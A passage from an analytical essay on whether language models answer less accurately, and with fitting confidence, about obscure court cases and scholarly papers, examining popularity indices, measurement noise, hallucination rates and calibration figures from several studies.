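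Mozafari and colleagues take their low figure as a sign that page views become unreliable for obscure entities. The narrow range must explain part of it, but another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't explain everything. They asked the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular and turned its answers into a ranking. Among the sparse entities, that ranking correlated at 0.308 with the number of mentions, about three times the figure for page views. Both figures cover the same entities over the same range, so page views did miss some of the order. However, using the model's own ranking to test its confidence would be circular.

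The sample from Hong and colleagues has the advantage of a very wide range, with popularity scores from under 30 to over 1.4 million. Over a narrower range, popularity and frequency can rank concepts in completely different orders. The three concepts with the most page views were Wikipedia, Barack Obama and India, in that order. Their order by mentions in the Pile was the reverse, and India had nearly four times as many mentions as Obama.

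Counting errors also affect these results, since even a perfect index would correlate poorly with a bad count. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a text search finds the right entity. They labelled the entities mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, giving "Buffalo" the city and "Buffalo" the football team different codes. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved by code were about the intended entity. That share fell as low as 84% when they searched for an entity's main name, and as low as 27% when the search included every alias and ignored capital letters.

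He and colleagues added up the matches for all of an entity's aliases, so noisy counts may partly explain their low correlation. Mozafari and colleagues filtered their aliases, and Hong and colleagues left out ambiguous concepts.

Some counting errors raise a correlation instead, because they lower both measures for the same concept. The least popular concepts in Hong and colleagues' sample include the video game *Dark Souls*, which has a popularity score of 27 and is mentioned 49 times in the Pile. The game has sold millions of copies. Both numbers may be low because they refer to the page title "Dark Souls (video game)", a phrase that few people would write.

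### Mentions of the item and mentions of the fact

Even a perfect count of how often the training text mentions a case would not show whether those passages also name the author. To test how much this matters, Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on their labelled version of Wikipedia, split into 10.5 million chunks. They then asked the models questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity. Each question has a subject, such as a television show, and an answer, such as the network that broadcast it.

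One study compared accuracy with five predictors: page views for the subject, page views for the answer, and separate counts of the text chunks that mention the subject, the answer, and both. The count of chunks mentioning both tracked accuracy best. Subject page views, the usual measure in this field, tracked it less closely. One model correctly answered about 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions.

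The same trend appeared in three models from other developers that were trained on broader collections of text. The chunk counts for these models were only a proxy, because they came from Wikipedia and not from their full training data. Joint mentions in Wikipedia, a single well-organised source, still predicted accuracy better than page views did.

For the authorship of *Amistad*, the matching count is the number of passages that name both the case and Story. For the obscure contract dispute, there may be only one such passage, at the top of the opinion. If fifty later courts cited the contract case, its citation count and PageRank would rise, but there might still be only one passage that names its author.

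A case's PageRank score should be a better proxy for the frequency of some facts than of others. Nearly every full citation gives the court and the year of the decision, so those facts appear in the training text about as often as the case is cited. The name of the opinion's author appears much less often. If a model's accuracy on authorship rises only slowly with PageRank, one reason may be that PageRank is a poor measure of how often the text names the author.

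How the text refers to the two entities may also matter. For facts with more than ten joint mentions, Gottesman and colleagues found that those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of passages that spelled out both names rather than using a pronoun or a description. The difference was largest for facts with over 1,000 joint mentions. A long judicial opinion that names its author once and then uses "we" contains few such passages.

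Joint mentions don't fully explain a model's answers either. He and colleagues asked an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters to confirm marriages between a person with at least 100,000 mentions in Dolma and a person with at most 1,000, naming the spouses in both orders. The model confirmed 70.9% of the marriages when the question began with the famous spouse and 45.0% when it began with the obscure one, even though the number of joint mentions was the same. When both spouses had at least 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference.

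He and colleagues suggest that the cause is word order in ordinary text, where the better-known entity tends to be the subject and come first. A question about who wrote an obscure opinion has the less favourable order, because it begins with a rarely mentioned case and asks for a judge who is probably mentioned more often. Their test used yes-or-no questions about people and places, so the effect may differ when a model has to produce a judge's name.

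Timing also matters. During training, the largest model in *LMEnt* lost some facts that had over 1,000 joint mentions and learned others that had ten or fewer. Even an exact count of joint mentions would therefore predict a model's answers imperfectly.

### How a noisy index flattens a slope

An imperfect index scatters the points on a chart, but it also makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. Let F be the logarithm of an item's training-data frequency, and suppose that accuracy Y rises with it in a straight line:

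Y = α + βF + u

Here β is the true slope, and u stands for everything else that affects accuracy. Researchers can't observe F, so they use an index Z = F + e, where e is the index's error. Statisticians call the error classical if it is pure noise, unrelated to F or u. The slope of the best-fitting line through a chart of Y against Z is the covariance of Y and Z divided by the variance of Z:

slope = Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Z) = β × Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(e))

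The squared correlation between the index and the true log frequency is the same fraction:

ρ² = Cov(F, Z)² / (Var(F) × Var(Z)) = Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(e))

The measured slope is therefore ρ²β. Suppose accuracy really rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in frequency. An index with a correlation of 0.8 would leave 64% of that slope, or 6.4 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it would leave 1%, or 0.1 points, which no study of ordinary size could distinguish from zero.

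The next table applies the formula to the correlations in the corpus checks. The results are rough because those are rank correlations, while the formula uses the ordinary correlation with log frequency.

| Index and sample | Correlation | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Page views, 525 concepts (Hong and colleagues) | 0.814 | 66% |
| Page views, most and least mentioned entities (Mozafari and colleagues) | 0.755 | 57% |
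| Page views, most mentioned entities only | 0.408 | 17% |
| Links in a network of facts (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.308 | 9% |
| Wikidata statements (He and colleagues) | 0.255 | 7% |
| Page views, least mentioned entities only | 0.101 | 1% |

The slope shrinks less if the index has a fixed spread. Under classical error, noise makes the index's values more spread out than the true log frequencies. It can't stretch percentiles, because they always run from 0 to 100. If a researcher rescales the index and the log frequencies to have the same standard deviation, the slope is multiplied by ρ instead of ρ². A correlation of 0.8 then leaves 80% of the slope, and a correlation of 0.1 leaves 10%. Dahl and colleagues' PageRank percentiles are closer to this case, so squaring the correlation would probably overstate how much their index reduces the slope.

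Noise in the index distorts comparisons between confidence and accuracy less. If a model's accuracy falls by 70 points from head to tail while its confidence falls by 30, then with a correlation of 0.8 and classical error, a researcher would measure falls of about 45 and 19 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy would appear to widen by about 26 points instead of 40, so the study would understate how much overconfidence grows. But it would still correctly show confidence falling three-sevenths as much as accuracy.

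This makes accuracy a useful control. If neither accuracy nor confidence changes with the index, the index may be too noisy to reveal a relationship. If accuracy rises clearly while confidence stays flat, random error in the index is a poor explanation for the flat confidence, because it would have weakened both trends. This reasoning fails if the error is related to either accuracy or confidence. For example, judges cite some procedural cases constantly, and a model might be confident about those cases because their names are familiar, even if the training text seldom includes the names of the judges who wrote the opinions.

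An index that is more accurate for some cases than for others can also make a straight-line relationship look curved. If PageRank ordered famous cases well and obscure ones badly, the error rate would seem almost constant across the obscure cases and then drop steeply among the famous ones. This could explain part of the curve in Dahl and colleagues' error rates, in addition to the distortion from percentiles.

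### Counting court cases in a training corpus

A direct check of a legal index would compare citation scores with the number of times a training corpus mentions each case. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, collected documents on 32 Supreme Court cases from the training corpus Dolma. They searched for topic keywords and the names of the parties, and kept documents of fewer than about 4,000 words. The number per case ranged from 57 for *Lange v. California*, about police entering private property without a warrant, to 2,005 for a case about immigrants who came to the United States as children. They were measuring the political leanings of training text, so they didn't compare these counts with any citation score.

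These numbers are a poor measure of how often Dolma mentions the cases. The search found 1,047 documents for *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a dispute about the structure of a consumer protection agency, but only 187 for *Citizens United*, the landmark ruling on corporate spending in elections, and 87 for *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which protected employees from being fired for being gay. The results depended heavily on the choice of keywords, and the length limit excluded many full judicial opinions, which contain most citations. The paper also reports two different counts for *Baze v. Rees*, a case about lethal injection, with 206 documents in the text and 927 in the table.

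A document can mention a case without including the fact a model would need. The search for *McDonald v. Chicago*, a 2010 ruling on handguns, found an article about Barack Obama's record on gun control. The passage that mentions the decision names four Supreme Court justices, but not Samuel Alito, who wrote the lead opinion. A count of documents about *McDonald* would include this article, but the passage would not help a model learn who wrote the opinion and might even strengthen the link between the case and the wrong justices.

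A better check would be fairly easy, because court cases are simpler to count than most entities. A reference such as "40 U.S. 518" almost always means *Amistad*, while "Buffalo" could be a city, a team or an animal. Researchers could sample cases from every PageRank band, including cases that no court has cited, and count how often each case's name and reporter reference appear in an open corpus. They could also count how many of those passages name the opinion's author, then report how well PageRank predicts both counts within each band.

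The result would apply most directly to models trained on that corpus. A commercial developer may have bought extra legal text or filtered out most court opinions, and either choice could change how often a case appears in the training data. The order of the cases would stay the same if every count changed by the same factor, but removing opinions while keeping news articles would change it by favouring cases that made headlines over cases that judges cite.

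## Do models know prominent items better than obscure ones?

Language models usually answer questions about prominent items more accurately than questions about obscure ones. Two 2023 studies showed this for entities such as people and places. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rises with that count. When they retrained a model without the relevant documents for some questions, it answered fewer of those questions correctly. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues wrote the PopQA questions to test the effect of popularity, which they measured by Wikipedia page views. They found that models' memory is reliable only for popular entities.

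Dahl and colleagues ran a similar test on court cases, using models from 2023 that are far weaker than today's. The scores are out of date, but how accuracy varied from case to case still matters because later legal studies haven't repeated the same questions.

### How the court-case test worked

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of federal court: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They spread each sample across years, and the lower-court samples across circuits or states as well, so that busy periods and places wouldn't dominate. The Supreme Court cases date from 1794 to 2015, the appeals court cases from 1895 to 2019, and the district court cases from 1932 to 2019. All the cases appear in the standard printed reporters, so the sample leaves out unpublished decisions, which are probably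 even more obscure.

The easiest of the fourteen tasks were to determine whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is, and who wrote the opinion. Harder tasks were to determine whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, and to provide a quotation, a precedent that the opinion cites, or the year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest were to determine whether two cases agree, and to state a case's facts, procedural position, later history, core legal question and central holding (the legal rule it stands for).

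Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with over 200,000 queries to each. They asked most questions both on their own and after three worked examples, and their main results come from the version with examples.

For nine of the tasks, the answers were checked against metadata from separate legal databases. The models had probably been trained on many of the court opinions but not on these databases.

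The last five tasks had no answer key, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice with some randomness switched on and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. They did this for 100 cases per level. This method misses errors repeated in both answers, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

The true error rate was much higher, at least for central holdings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked one answer by hand for each of 300 cases. They favoured answers that had passed the contradiction test, as 115 of the 300 had. Only 42 were right.

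### Accuracy by level of court

On the questions with an answer key, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. When Dahl and colleagues pooled these questions, every model did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on district court cases.

GPT-4 hallucinated least about Supreme Court cases and most about district court cases, but only when the average includes the question of which court decided the case. The prompt for that question includes the citation, which is enough to identify the Supreme Court because every case in the *U.S. Reports* comes from it. A citation to the *Federal Reporter* leaves 13 appeals courts to choose from, and one to the *Federal Supplement* leaves 94 district courts. Across the six questions used for all three levels, GPT-4's average hallucination rate was 56% for the Supreme Court, 61% for the appeals courts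 and 62% for the district courts. Without the question about the court, the rates are 67%, 63% and 58%, which reverses the order.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4 knew district court cases best, because it abstained more often on some questions about lower courts, and abstentions count as not hallucinating. It was also more likely to accept that lower-court cases were real, which was always the right answer. To avoid the abstention problem, the next table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that were correct, calculated from the published hallucination and abstention rates. It leaves out the question of whether a case exists.

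| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 55% | 50% | not asked |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Name a precedent that it cites | 17% | 4% | 7% |
| What is its citation? | 14% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Quote from the opinion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is now highest for Supreme Court cases on every question except quotation, where GPT-4 failed completely. But some of that lead also comes from having fewer possible answers. The Supreme Court has had nine seats since 1869, so a model that knew only the year of a case could guess the author correctly about 11% of the time, close to Llama 2's 12%. Guessing the author of a lower-court opinion is much harder because there are many more judges.

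The question about affirming or reversing avoids this problem because it has two possible answers at both court levels, so a guess is right half the time. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was right for 55% of Supreme Court cases and 50% of appeals court cases. Without examples, it was right for 60% and 50%. GPT-4 therefore had some information about how Supreme Court cases ended and apparently none about how appeals court cases ended. The other three models, when given examples, were right close to 50% of the time at both levels.

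Models showed little sign of knowing appeals court cases better than district court cases. GPT-4 named the author and a cited precedent correctly more often for district court cases, perhaps because that sample contains no cases from before 1932. It contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases. With only 100 cases per level, the difference between appeals and district courts could be due to chance.

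A model can also reach high accuracy by tending to say yes. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 accepted 99.6% of the real Supreme Court cases and 99.9% of the real district court cases. When Dahl and colleagues asked about invented cases, it accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court cases. It could tell real cases from fakes to some extent for the Supreme Court, but hardly at all for the district courts.

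GPT-4 showed no such difference. It accepted 80% of real Supreme Court cases and none of the fake ones, compared with 83% of real district court cases and 7% of fake ones. However, some of the fakes may have been easy to spot because of their invented names, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*.

### Circuits, years and PageRank

To compare the appeals courts, Dahl and colleagues pooled the four models and used only cases decided after 1981, because the youngest circuit dates from 1982. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second (New York), the Third (Pennsylvania) and the First (Maine and nearby states). They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

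Dahl and colleagues call the D.C. result counterintuitive and don't explain it. The court may owe its reputation to a few major rulings on federal agencies, while a random sample would consist mostly of its other cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked the circuits by reputation, not by a citation score, so the result doesn't show that a prominence index failed.

Guessing may also have shaped the map, including part of the Ninth Circuit's lead, because the models tended to over-report prominent courts. A model that answered "Ninth Circuit" for every appeals case would be right about the court for all Ninth Circuit cases and wrong for all the others.

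The results by state have a similar problem. The models did well on district court cases from New York, as one might expect, but also on those from Hawaii and Idaho. Hawaii and Idaho have one district court each, so identifying the state is enough to identify the court. New York has four, so the models' good result there is more impressive.

The models were most accurate on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and least accurate on the oldest and newest cases. The newest cases in the sample were eight years old when the models came out, so the opinions were probably available for training, but later courts and commentators had had less time to write about them. The poor results for the oldest cases are harder to reconcile with PageRank, which tends to favour old cases.

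Dahl and colleagues also plotted hallucination rates for Supreme Court cases against PageRank percentile. Hallucinations became less common as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the decline steepened sharply around the 90th percentile, so these models knew the most prominent cases much better than the rest. Part of this steepening may come from the percentile scale.

Llama 2's line has no such bend. One likely reason is that its accuracy was too low for prominence to make much difference. With examples in the prompt, it answered that none of the 5,000 real Supreme Court cases existed, gave the wrong citation for 95% of them, and failed to produce an accurate quotation for 99%. The line pools all the tasks, and the answers about existence flatten it because they were the same for famous and obscure cases.

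### Is prominence the cause?

The PageRank comparison is better evidence than the comparison between court levels because all its cases come from the same court and the same reporter. Differences in court or reporter therefore can't explain why the models did better on prominent cases.

A case's age could explain at least part of the link between its prominence and how well models know it. If Warren-era cases have high PageRank scores and are also easier for models for some other reason, such as cleaner digital text, then an effect of age would look like an effect of prominence. Dahl and colleagues sampled evenly across years, but that doesn't remove the correlation between a case's age and its PageRank. They report the two trends separately and don't compare prominent and obscure cases from the same year.

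Adjusting for age could also remove part of the effect of prominence, because older cases have gathered more citations and commentary, and models may learn from them.

Lucky guesses could also make models more accurate on prominent cases. The models named certain justices too often. If those justices also wrote a large share of the prominent opinions, a model that guessed one of their names would be right more often about prominent cases without knowing who wrote any of them.

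Researchers could test both explanations by comparing high- and low-PageRank opinions that the same justice wrote in the same year. Age and a preference for that justice's name would then affect both groups equally. Dahl and colleagues published their questions and answers, so anyone could run this comparison.

The best evidence so far that prominence itself matters comes from outside law. Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data and saw accuracy fall, and no legal study has done the equivalent. Prominence seems likely to matter for court cases too, but the size of its effect in the legal data is uncertain.

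### Newer models and less famous cases

Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers collected court filings with AI-invented citations, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and wrote 92 similar prompts. The models' replies contained over 8,000 case citations, which they checked in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw.

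A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reporter reference belonged to different cases. For example, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A correct citation to a real case did not count as hallucinated, even if the case didn't support the argument.

The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limits the conclusion to free and low-cost models.

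These rates aren't comparable with the ones from 2023, when Dahl and colleagues chose the cases and included thousands that a model would never have brought up. In the newer test, the models chose which cases to cite, and a model can keep its error rate low by citing only famous ones.

GPT-4o cited less prominent cases than the GPT-3.5 models did, yet made far fewer errors. The cases cited by the GPT-3.5 models had a median of over 500 citations each, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. This suggests that GPT-4o knew more about obscure cases.

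The rise for GPT-5.1 might mean that newer models cite cases they recall less reliably. But Liu and colleagues don't break down errors by prominence, which would be hard because an invented case has no citation count.

Hallucination rates are much higher under a tougher standard. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 open-ended legal questions with follow-ups, and required a source for each factual claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Without web search, the rates were 33.5% for GPT-5.2 with thinking, 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the questions concern general rules, such as whether a witness's testimony is admissible, and Fan and colleagues didn't sort them by case prominence. The results therefore show that legal errors persisted in stronger models, but not whether obscure cases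 caused them.

### Scholarly references

Academic papers also have public citation counts, so they allow a similar test. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

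For 81 of the references to real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's version matched the true one, using a text-similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the paper's citation count was 0.75. However, a reference with serious errors could still score high, as one with the wrong co-authors, journal, volume and pages got 0.798.

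The correlation excludes the invented references because they have no true version to match. It therefore shows that GPT-4.1 recalled the details of highly cited papers better, but not that it invented fewer of them. Niimi also split all 100 references at the median citation count, and the highly cited half scored much better. But invented papers have no citations, so if they were put in the low-citation half, they would create part of that gap even if GPT-4.1 recalled real papers equally well.

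Niimi finds that accuracy starts to improve quickly at about 90 citations and that recall becomes nearly perfect at 1,248. An earlier version, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), put these thresholds at roughly 100 and 1,000. Both depend on the sample, so neither is a firm boundary. The lower threshold is where a fitted curve crosses halfway between the worst and best similarity scores, so a different worst reference would move it. The upper threshold is the lowest citation count among a cluster of nearly perfect references.

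GPT-4.1 still made errors in citing some papers far above the upper threshold. It gave the wrong year, journal and final author for a paper with 12,218 citations, and added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of another with 19,612.

Among the partly wrong references, the model's accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, while its accuracy on journal names stayed near zero until about 1,000 citations. Titles and first authors appear wherever people discuss a paper, but journal names appear mainly in reference lists.

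The model's accuracy on publication year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi compares four faulty references with their correct versions, and the model dated all four 2023, although the papers are from 2020 to 2022.

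### Model size and topic frequency

In a much larger study, *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) examined how far bigger models reduce the problem. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and analysed nearly 9,000 of the references. They measured each topic's prominence by the number of scholarly works on it in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing pupils from dropping out of rural schools.

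An automated tool, SourceVerify, scored each reference against public records, and another model scored its relevance to the topic. The two scores were combined into a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers validated it. The tool agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never passed a fake reference as real.

In 37 of the 38 models, quality rose with the number of works on the topic, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Smith and colleagues then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the results of 16 models of known size:

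quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters can do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works. The curve explains 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%.

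The next table applies the formula to the most and least common topics.

| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The smallest model does badly on both topics, so the difference between them is small. Llama 2 may have shown little difference on court cases for the same reason, although the curve describes academic references and Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, was larger than the smallest model. Real models at the bottom of the curve repeated themselves. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different dates.

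Smith and colleagues explain the curve by supposing that a model stores more facts than it can keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. In their account, frequent facts leave a stronger trace, and larger models have less interference. The results fit this explanation but would also fit others.

Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Legal citations changed in the same way from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. This newer evidence is more encouraging than that of Mallen and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models improved mainly on popular entities and hardly at all on obscure ones.

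The number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure because it also affects how hard the question is. A model can answer the climate question with any ten of 1.2 million works, including the most famous, while ten correct references on rural school dropout would be almost a third of the catalogue's works on that topic. Some of the apparent effect of frequency therefore comes from having more right answers available, much as the question about the court was easier for Supreme Court cases.

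The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. Their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparing only those two topics exaggerates the trend. Across all 24, DeepSeek's quality had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the number of works. Its average was 0.847, so the other 23 topics must have averaged about 0.87. For DeepSeek, prominence made little difference over most of the range, and the large drop came at the most obscure end.

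## Does confidence fall along with accuracy on obscure items?

Users could allow for a model's extra mistakes about obscure cases if its confidence in those answers were lower too. Dahl and colleagues estimated both accuracy and confidence for each model. Their published figures suggest that three of the four models were less confident about lower-court cases, but still far too confident.

### Ten samples per question

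Three of the models were proprietary and their token probabilities weren't available, so Dahl and colleagues measured sampling agreement. They asked each question once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and ten more times at temperature 1. Then they counted how many of the ten replies matched the first answer.

Temperature controls how random the replies are. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it gives three judges' names probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, but a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Samples at the lower temperature would agree more often and make the model look more confident than its original probabilities imply.

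Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence on any one question. If its true probability for an answer is 0.5, it will produce exactly five matches only about a quarter of the time. This randomness can also make a perfectly calibrated model appear miscalibrated. If a model has a true probability of 0.5 on every question and gets half of them right, its measured confidence will still miss 0.5 by an average of 0.12, so its ECE will be about 0.12. Dahl and colleagues' bias correction addresses a separate problem, the limited number of answers in each bin.

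The noise is smaller when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, and it mostly averages out over thousands of questions. Average confidence is therefore more reliable than the ECE. The calibration table's heading gives 100 cases per court level, but the standard errors, mostly 0.006 or less, fit the full samples of 5,000.

### The models were overconfident overall

Dahl and colleagues pooled the questions that had an answer key and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. They report that the models tended to be overconfident, so GPT-4's confidence was about 19 percentage points too high on average and Llama 2's about 42.

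Much of Llama 2's error came from denying that any of the real cases existed when the prompt included examples. It gave the same answer almost every time it was asked, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on that question was at least 0.996 at every court level.

Dahl and colleagues write that the calibration error was toward overconfidence "in all cases", but their table contains exceptions. Without examples, PaLM 2 correctly accepted 98.4% of the real district court cases, with an ECE of 0.183. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence could explain less than 0.02 of that error. PaLM 2 must have been underconfident on this question, with an average confidence of little more than 0.80. The statement seems to describe each model's overall tendency, and it is more reliable for questions that the models usually got wrong.

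GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models but a higher ECE than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Dahl and colleagues conclude that its hallucinations were more likely to mislead users than those of the other two. The pooled ECE can't establish this because it mixes right and wrong answers, but the figures for individual questions give the conclusion some support.

### Estimating average confidence from the tables

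The published tables give accuracy and ECE for each question and court level, but not average confidence. It can be estimated from the other two. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so

average confidence ≈ accuracy + ECE

If the model is underconfident in some bins, its average confidence is lower than this sum, so the sum is an upper limit, apart from the small effect of the bias correction. It is most reliable where the model was usually wrong and the ECE was large.

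The next table applies the formula to the question of who wrote the opinion, using the prompts with examples. The confidence figures were calculated from the published tables and don't appear in the paper.

| Model | Supreme Court: accuracy | Supreme Court: confidence | Appeals courts: accuracy | Appeals courts: confidence | District courts: accuracy | District courts: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
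| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were clearly less confident about authors in the lower courts. GPT-4's figures were nearly the same without examples in the prompt, at 0.64, 0.39 and 0.38. Llama 2 was instead more confident about appeals court authors than Supreme Court authors, although it named fewer than 1% of the appeals court authors correctly.

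GPT-4's confidence fell by 25 points from the Supreme Court to the district courts, while its accuracy fell by only 12, so the gap between them narrowed from 45 points to 32. Overconfidence therefore didn't grow as cases became more obscure. But accuracy started at 20%, so it had much less room to fall than confidence did.

GPT-4's results look less favourable when measured as the ratio of confidence to accuracy. Its confidence was about 3 times its accuracy for Supreme Court authors, 11 times for appeals court authors and 5 times for district court authors. Its average confidence of 0.39 for the appeals courts would suggest about two correct names in every five, but it got only about one in 27 right.

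The same figures imply that when GPT-4 was wrong about Supreme Court authors, its average confidence was at least 0.57. Its right answers made up 20% of the total, so they contributed at most 0.20 to the overall average of 0.65, and the wrong answers contributed the rest. PaLM 2's average confidence when wrong was at most 0.33, so on this question, at least, GPT-4's errors did look more convincing.

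GPT-4's wrong answers about district court authors had an average confidence of between 0.35 and 0.43, so it was less consistent when it named the wrong district judge than when it named the wrong Supreme Court justice. This lower consistency is a useful but weak warning sign, because a wrong name still came up in more than a third of the samples.

Part of the fall in confidence may come from the number of possible answers. If a model had only the year of a Supreme Court case to work from and guessed evenly among nine justices, it would repeat its first answer about 11% of the time. With 90 lower-court judges to choose from, it would do so about 1% of the time. Its confidence would match its accuracy in both situations, but the drop would come from the larger pool of names rather than from any recognition that the case was obscure.

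The same problem is worse for the question of which court decided the case, because the citation in the prompt leaves far more possible courts at the lower levels. GPT-4's estimated confidence was 1.00 for the Supreme Court, 0.85 for the appeals courts and 0.31 for the district courts, while its accuracy was 1.00, 0.51 and 0.17.

Asking whether the court affirmed or reversed would be a fairer test, because that question has the same number of possible answers at each court level. However, adding the ECE to the accuracy doesn't give a reliable average confidence for this question. For GPT-3.5 on appeals court cases, with no examples in the prompt, the sum is 1.06, which is impossible because confidence can't exceed 1. The published accuracy seems to weight "affirm" and "reverse" equally however common each is, so it isn't the accuracy used in the ECE.

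GPT-4's confidence in its citations is hard to interpret because, with examples in the prompt, it declined to give a citation for 73% of district court cases. Its average confidence could be as high as 0.83 if those refusals count as correct, but no more than 0.10 if they count as wrong. The authorship figures don't have this problem because all four models abstained on fewer than 3% of those questions.

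### A low error from failing at almost everything

PaLM 2 gave the wrong citation for 99.9% of district court cases, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on that question was only 0.001. By this measure, its confidence closely matched its very low accuracy.

PaLM 2's average confidence was only about 0.002 because its samples disagreed. When it couldn't give the correct citation, it produced a different volume and page number nearly every time, so only about one sample in 500 matched the first answer. Confidence near zero was correct here, since the model's accuracy was about 0.001.

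This is a form of calibration, but a user could see it only by asking the question several times. PaLM 2 never abstained on these questions, so someone who asked once would have received a citation with no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

The low ECE also doesn't show that PaLM 2's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Only about five of its 5,000 answers were right, too few for a useful test. Assigning zero confidence to every district court citation would also have given an ECE of about 0.001.

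A model that gets nearly everything wrong can have a low or a high ECE. Llama 2 got almost all the district court citations and authors wrong, but its ECE was 0.051 for citations and 0.481 for authors. The ECE was higher for authors because Llama 2 repeated its wrong answers more often. Random guesses at a volume and page rarely match, while a model can easily repeat the same judge's name.

PaLM 2's low pooled ECE partly reflects questions of this kind. Its ECE was 0.142 on questions about who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, which it sometimes answered correctly. A model that gives varied wrong answers can therefore rank better on pooled ECE than one that is right more often but tends to repeat the same wrong answers.

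### Did calibration get worse in the lower courts?

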